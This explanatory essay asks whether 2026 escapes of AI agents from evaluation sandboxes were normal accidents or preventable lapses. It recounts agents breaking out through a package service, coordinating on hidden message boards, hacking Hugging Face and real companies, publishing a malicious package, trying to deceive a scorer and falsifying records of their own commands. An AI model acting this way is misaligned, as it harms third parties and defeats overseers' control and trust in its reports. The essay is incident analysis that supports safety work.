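# Are escapes from AI evaluation sandboxes normal accidents or preventable lapses?

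## What an evaluation sandbox is and what counts as an escape

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computer environment for testing an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take many actions on a computer by itself. The sandbox is meant to keep those actions from affecting anything outside it. An escape, in the broad sense, is any case in which an agent under test acts on systems outside its test. Several escapes were disclosed in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security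 Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was published no later than 4 August and describes agents under test that had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

Two older schools of thought about accidents disagree on whether a well-run organisation would have prevented these escapes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled (leaving little time to recover) will produce some accidents however well people run them. He called these normal accidents. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents because of the way they work.

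If escapes are normal accidents, a developer who repairs the fault behind one escape should expect another by a different route, and the main decision is which tests are worth running at all. If they are preventable lapses, care, money and discipline should make them very rare, and an organisation that has one bears some responsibility for it. The second view reached the press early. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes the failures as "avoidable security mistakes", although it also covers OpenAI's agents, which escaped through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it.

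### How a test runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" to mean a single test with defined inputs and a defined measure of success. The test harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, records what it does and scores the result. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together, so the same model may behave differently in a different harness.

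Most of the 2026 incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests or close relatives of them. The flag is a short piece of text that the testers have hidden on a practice machine, and the agent must break into that machine to read it. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, contains a small example. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness starts the practice machine, often with a second machine for the agent to work from, and copies in whatever files the task needs.
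2. It sends the model an instruction (find a flag in such and such a format) and a list of tools, typically a command line and a way to run Python programs.
3. The model replies with text. Where the text contains a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder, the harness carries out the command inside the sandbox and sends back the output.
4. The model reads the output, reasons about it and asks for the next command. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, which in AISI's example is thirty messages.
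5. A scorer, a small program in this case, checks whether the flag appears in the answer. AISI's example allows three attempts.
6. The harness saves a transcript, the complete record of messages, commands and results.

The model runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the harness also stays outside and sends commands in at the model's request. The sandbox therefore confines the effects of commands, and an escape means that commands took effect somewhere the testers did not intend. The model need not have copied itself to another computer, and Anthropic reports that none of its models did so.

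The scorer in this example also checks only for the flag, so an agent that finds the flag somewhere else gets the same score as one that breaks into the practice machine.

AISI divides isolation into three parts, which testers can set separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from breaking out to the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls what the model can reach over a network, including the internet. A tester can remove network isolation by accident. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, the settings that Inspect generates for its standard type of sandbox cut off the network entirely. A custom settings file replaces the generated one, including the line that cuts off the network. The underlying software then allows outbound internet access by default,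 unless the tester adds that line to the custom file. AISI describes this as a general hazard, not as the cause of any of the 2026 incidents.

### Why testers remove safeguards and leave a connection

Developers normally surround a released model with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. With the classifiers on, a hacking test would largely measure the classifiers. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gives this as the reason for running the ExploitGym test without them. The company wants to know the most a model can do so that it can decide which safeguards the released version needs. AISI switches the classifiers off for the same purpose, with the developers' agreement. Anthropic's tests kept one safeguard, since the models had been through their usual safety training and were not the "helpful-only"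 versions that the company sometimes uses in testing.

This is a sound reason to remove a filter that blocks actions, but a much weaker reason to go without monitoring that only observes, because observing doesn't change the score. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in question without monitoring that they use elsewhere. Removing safeguards also makes safety depend more on the sandbox. Anthropic says of its own practice, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

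Full containment is awkward, however, because an agent solving a realistic problem needs software, and much software comes in packages that programmers download from public collections on the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a package service that another company made and OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the public collections and passed them on. In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", with package installation as the only use of the network. That was a fair description of the design, but the isolation depended on Artifactory's security because it was connected to both the agents and the internet.

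AISI went further and gave its agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. When it released its sandboxing toolkit, the institute had explained that testers can hardly predict which tools a model will need in a long task, and that many existing sandboxes were secure but ruled out using the internet or the file system. A tester who closes every connection may measure how well an agent works without the software it needs.

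Developers use similar environments to train and test models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same kind of sandbox, with the same package service, for some training and some evaluation. Agents can therefore escape during training too, and OpenAI found that its agents had gained unintended internet access in training experiments before the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike a test, training can also make a model more likely to repeat a trick that earned a high score.

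### Three kinds of escape

A *breakout* is an escape in which the agent defeated a working barrier. The Hugging Face incident was a breakout. According to OpenAI, one agent tried to reach the internet on 9 July, the company's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got round them by exploiting the package service.

An *open-path incident* is an escape through a connection that people had left open by mistake. The term is based on Anthropic's statement that its models reached the internet "via an open path". The models had internet access in those tests, although according to the prompt they did not. The tests ran in an environment operated by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its own models had reached a real website from an Irregular test environment, and stressed that they had done so without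 a sophisticated escape or a zero-day.

An *out-of-scope action* is a harmful or unsanctioned act by an agent that was deliberately given internet access. AISI, for example, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI is firm that no model escaped its sandbox, and in the strict sense that is right, because the agents used access that AISI had given them, though for something it had not foreseen. The broad sense of "escape" covers the case because the agents acted on people and systems outside the test.

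The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned its clients that conflating the disclosures would lead to the wrong remedies. The warning makes sense because a stricter check of network settings would have closed Irregular's open path but would not have addressed an unknown flaw in a package service that was supposed to be reachable.

The choice of a typical case can also settle the dispute between the two theories before anyone has argued for either. Someone who thinks first of the breakout will picture an unknown flaw that was on no checklist and favor Perrow's theory, while someone who thinks first of the open path will ask why nobody tested the connection and see a lapse.

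The labels also don't show who or what was at fault. OpenAI's breakout depended on a flaw that nobody there knew about, but also on a decision to let agents reach a service connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes its open path to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and Perrow's followers might cite such an unnoticed gap between two organisations as evidence of a normal accident. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The labels describe the state of the barrier at the time (holding, missing or deliberately open). Whether better management would have changed the outcome has to be argued case by case.

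### Cheating inside the test

A fourth kind of event, cheating, is more common and usually does less damage. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Cheating overlaps with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on the damage to the measurement. Under its definition, an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what a test is supposed to measure and how the testers built it. Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where an agent obtains the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the work.

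AISI found that every model it examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time in hacking tests, with no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating, not attempts. In their centre's records, agents cheated in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, by looking up flags and walkthroughs online. On an internal test, agents cheated in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Both sets of findings are lower bounds.

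Most cheating harms nobody outside the test, but it can come close to an escape. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, published by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, describes a benchmark that the American firm Frontier Security gave to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model fetched the answer key from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which it could reach because of a list of permitted sites drawn up for package maintenance. The testers had not meant the connection to be used this way, but the model only copied a public file, and ComplexDiscovery treats the case as cheating, not an escape.

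One of AISI's own cases is harder to classify. A mistake in the set-up made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less carefully built systems. AISI classifies the case as cheating, but it also fits the broad definition of an escape because the model acted through a service outside the test.

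OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a September 2024 report on the abilities and risks of its new o1 models, describes an earlier case of a broken task and an unexpected way around it. In one capture-the-flag challenge, the practice machine had failed to start because of a bug. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training could not connect to the machine, so the model searched the test network. A misconfiguration gave it access to the control interface of the host computer that ran the practice machines. The model used that interface to start a new copy of the broken machine with an added command to print the flag, then read the flag from the log.

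By the definitions above, this was cheating through an open path. The host belonged to the test apparatus, and OpenAI says its security did not depend on the boundary the model crossed. The company called the behaviour "benign", the sort of troubleshooting it expects of a model. It also saw elements of power seeking, since the model, finding its goal impossible, gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal another way. The model did not need much hacking skill to reach the host, because it searched the network and found a path that someone had left open. With twelve attempts at each challenge, versions of about the same ability solved 43% of the high-school hacking challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3% of the professional ones.

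## How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July 2026, but since the spring agents had been misusing the service that let them out. Hugging Face gave its account in a short disclosure on 16 July and a long timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote and did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. They looked almost only at the week from 7 to 13 July, within limits that OpenAI had set. For events inside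 OpenAI before and after that week, the company is practically the only source.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI says it had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

### A package store that thousands of agents shared

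Artifactory, the package service, let agents install software without internet access. Many test and training runs shared it and used the same login, so an agent in one sandbox could find what an agent in another had left there. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent could leave a message using only its ordinary permission to install packages. OpenAI confirms that agents built the first message board without exploiting any flaw.

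Getting out did require a flaw. Artifactory was meant to limit agents' internet access but could reach the internet itself, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package had an indirect connection. Over three months, agents found several ways to do this. They also used Artifactory as a message board, where they posted methods that worked and other agents copied them.

### From a stray file to internet access

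The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to the store on 20 April. OpenAI lists it in a table of key events but gives no further details. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents, but the attempt failed and left a file in the store.

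An agent in another training run left the first real message on 12 May. It needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment, and in its written reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts) it considered that an agent elsewhere might have a copy. Its note in Artifactory read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store began to find such notes, and they added their own.

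Also on 13 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in the same experiment looked for the same file on Hugging Face. This agent had internet access by design, through a separate controlled service called WebCache. It used a stranger's Hugging Face access token, a string that works like a password, which was already publicly exposed.

On 26 May agents got Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for the first time, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens through WebCache. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a small program on its hosting service that could relay their requests to other sites. They first used the relay to search Google for a file they were missing. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. It also says that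 "around the same time" an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

The model behind most of the later attack entered training on 11 June. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives that date, based on software developer Simon Willison's notes from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. During training, the new model had access to Artifactory, including the messages that earlier models had left there. By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the service.

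### The June alert and the July outage

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. They created two administrator accounts within the hour, and by 29 June they were running their own code inside the service.

OpenAI's security monitoring picked up part of this on 27 June, when a tool flagged a port sweep: something on the research network was checking which machines would accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents in it were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and the agents carried on for another week.

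Late on 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity took Artifactory down. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and added code, which showed that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They shut it down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that this copy had started empty, so the old messages were gone. Staff removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route that the agents had used to become administrators and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

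Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which suggests that the new restrictions had some effect. But staff had treated the event as a server compromise, and the repair did not address communication between agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication mattered.

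### The restart and the second message board

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for several days. The earliest runs in their data began at about 21:00. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

Agents revived the message board the same day by writing short messages in folder names instead of files. They could still create folders in Artifactory's storage, and Willison notes that this required no login.

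The two main accounts give different start times, probably because they refer to different steps. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. They report that the agent that sent it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had spent the time in between testing what else it could do with them. They also found a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory, which other agents had started by 17:00.

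The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Many of the agents that joined had unsolvable tasks too. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

As traffic grew, the agents developed conventions for addressing one another, splitting files into pieces, and claiming or vetoing work. Some set up folders as personal mailboxes. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Coordination was still often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about forty seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none.

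Through the board, agents found a way to cheat within hours. ExploitGym generates its flags by a formula, and once the agents had worked it out, they could calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, but they held back because the test's instructions required them to use one particular flaw, and because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents then spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. They tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and learn how the scorer worked. That last effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

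### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents had been reaching the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory since 8 July, and on 9 July they acquired two footholds there. One was a computing sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The sandbox gave the agents a more flexible connection than Artifactory did. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The other foothold was a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Agents had found the login in a public archive of leaked text, and they used the account to store files and stolen credentials.

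The founder of the message board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of similar tests, and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. At about 09:40 on 10 July another agent found credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. For the rest of the day agents tried to open accounts and requested access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

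The same agent got much further early on 11 July. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. At 04:38 the agent used a malicious dataset to make one of those servers return confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that run its service. The credentials were on the message board by 05:04. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in. At about 16:00 one agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server, and within another 13 hours agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of computers managed as one).

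In total, about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. On the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. Some of the data belonged to other people. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. On 13 July, agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft request to merge the change, labelling the request a routine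 diagnostic. Nobody merged it, and the change never reached the live service.

Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the timeline, the agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. The last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

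The damage could have spread much further, because other developers download and run the models that Hugging Face hosts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. When the disclosure was published, the company was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

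The attack achieved little for the agents. Some were sent to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that ran the agents' tests, but they found none. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment.

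### The agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that came across the malicious datasets, identified them in its reasoning as an attack and declined to take part. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

The agents also used the board to stop one plan. An agent had found email credentials in the Modal customer's sandbox and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and no email was sent. The agent that asked recorded the vetoing agent's name as 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset.

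Such restraint was rare. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a human, and an automated search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that had considered it. One of them wrote that it had no user to notify, and another that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

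### How the two companies discovered it was one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so they used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on their own computers. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out and that the system resembled a tool for security research, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

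OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, by its own account as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still followed Hugging Face's account, describing the attack as an advance on earlier ones in which AI had only helped with single tasks such as writing phishing emails.

OpenAI learned what had happened through an alert about a different target, a research cluster inside OpenAI that agents under test took over on 19 July. OpenAI says this takeover was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but it involved some of the same materials. In one run, agents using another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to become administrators again. Agents also used a publicly known flaw in Linux to get from Artifactory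 to the machine it ran on. They then gained administrator control of the whole cluster and set up connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

Much of this happened after a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the system where OpenAI stored them, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59, they took control of the underlying machine. At 17:34, an agent solved the hacking challenge it had been given. Responders began to stop the tests three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert.

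In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It also found Hugging Face credentials among the files stored at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account. Willison's favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack by asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

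OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. It had already blocked ExploitGym from running, and it then removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the persistent research model. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face released its 23-page timeline, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more detail in the coming weeks. JFrog, meanwhile, had repaired Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

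### What the accounts leave unexplained

The largest gaps in OpenAI's account concern what its staff knew and did. OpenAI does not identify the internal team that saw forbidden internet access in late May, or say whom the team told. It also does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Responders had recognised the message board that day, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it on 5 and 6 July, and the company does not say where the information stopped being passed on. It does concede that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

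The sudden halt on 12 July also has no public explanation. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, since so many stopped at once and none had mentioned an approaching limit. OpenAI's table of events doesn't include the halt. The omission matters because the attack lost its coordinators a day and a half before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and nobody knows how much further it would have gone otherwise.

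Very little is public about the days that followed. OpenAI's table has no entries between the morning of 13 July and the alert on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July, but that period was outside their remit.

The accounts also differ on the number of credentials and the agents' motives. OpenAI reports that the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July had 14 of them, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives overlap, and an AI model classified the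 agents without a careful human check.

That last weakness affects much of what anyone knows about the agents' behaviour. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified the record of a command. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers may have missed subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They did not catch it lying about what it read, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

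## Tests that reached real systems through an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching for Claude models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, Anthropic found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On 27 July it tried to notify the victims, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

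The six runs make up three incidents, because four of them hit the same organisation. All three were open-path incidents in test environments that Irregular built. The prompts described a simulation without internet access and placed no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

### An invented company with a real website

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the test behind one of the three incidents. Irregular's engineers wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm access sensitive data in a production database. They invented a name for the firm, but it matched a little-known domain. Irregular normally checks such names against existing companies and websites, but the check missed this domain.

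The instructions gave both the firm's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

In Anthropic's four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated firm, found that a real firm with the same name was reachable over the internet, and broke in through basic weaknesses. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later assessed that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

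In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This assumption had some basis, because the name matched and the network let the model through. But the addresses in the instructions were not the company's, and the model almost never questioned its assumption.

### Two models that took the internet for a simulation

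Claude Mythos 5 was online by about its thirtieth action, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software, where it expected the fictional company's computers to download it. It then spent most of the run trying to get an account. PyPI required an email address, email providers required a phone number, and a phone number cost money, which the model tried several ways to obtain. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, and it published the package at around its 1,400th action.

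The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The model had no prior information about one of these companies, but that company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

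Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine. It also took the year shown by the systems, 2026, for a staged date. When the scanners began to install its package, it treated them as something the testers had scripted.

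The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, could not reach its intended target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. Unlike Mythos 5, it had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When it later noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

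Anthropic was at first somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself, but added that three unplanned incidents in three different tests could not support much of a comparison. When researchers later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The company has also revised its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still holds that cutting the environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents.

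### A fourth incident, from January

Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In a fourth incident from the set, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

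Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which does not rule out milder cases. A Claude model judging another may accept its faulty reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors did this when run on the Mythos 5 transcript, accepting the model's argument that nothing in its surroundings was real. The wider search did catch that incident again.

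The earliest incident in Anthropic's first disclosure was from April. The January incident means that agents had been getting out of Irregular's environments for about six months before anyone at either company noticed.

### One fault at four developers

In late July, Irregular began telling its other customers, and it notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI says that one of its models ran into the same clash of names, broke into the real website through a basic security weakness, and then found and used credentials for operating the site. By 4 August, when OpenAI published this account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

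Meta made a similar disclosure the next day. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report. *The Information* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had made changes inside the victim's systems, a detail repeated in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular called this the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed.

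Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. In May, during one of Irregular's tests, Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords until one worked in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says that the model stopped each time once it had identified the company as real. Google also said that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information.

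Four developers disclosed break-ins within two months, but all the cases trace back to one contractor whose environments were online when they should not have been. The disclosures are therefore much weaker evidence of how often sandboxes fail across the industry than their number suggests. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security problems as the rest.

Between them, the developers reported at least nine break-ins at separate organisations. That total counts at least one victim more than once, because Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain. The victims are unnamed in all these accounts, so outsiders cannot work out the true number.

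Anthropic's account conflicts with Irregular's claim that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario". The first three incidents in Anthropic's account each involved a different fictional scenario, and the clash of names explains only one of them. All three involved the open connection, so the fairest count is one fault that several scenarios exposed. Still, four developers had given Irregular their models, and each had a separate chance to catch the open connection. According to the published accounts, none of them found it before Anthropic's review.

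### Short deadlines and rare events

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It runs at least thousands of simulations in that time, under varying settings and on several models, normally including the one about to be released and another for comparison. By its count, models attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. The company says automatic monitoring was little help because hacking tests are full of permitted actions that look like attacks, and existing tools flag those too.

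The numbers are plausible. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, although that total may include tests that Irregular did not build, and Irregular doesn't publish its own total. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations would contain half an incident on average, so staff who read every transcript would probably have found nothing.

The attacks were rare enough to go unnoticed, but the open connection was presumably there throughout every run in an affected environment, whether or not the model used it. Requesting any outside website before the test began would probably have revealed it.

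Meta and OpenAI call the fault a misconfiguration, which suggests that someone chose the wrong setting. Anthropic uses that word too, but also blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations for tests that typically did have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, and it now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. If "misunderstanding" is the more accurate description, a technician checking the settings might have seen the connection and thought it was meant to be there.

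### The UK institute's deliberate connection

Unsanctioned behaviour was far more common in the UK institute's test, which deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI ran its challenge 122 times, using seven models and two practice networks, and the unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns against reading the 19 actions as separate incidents, since most of them were part of one agent's sustained effort.

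These agents had more guidance than the ones in Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted networks. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

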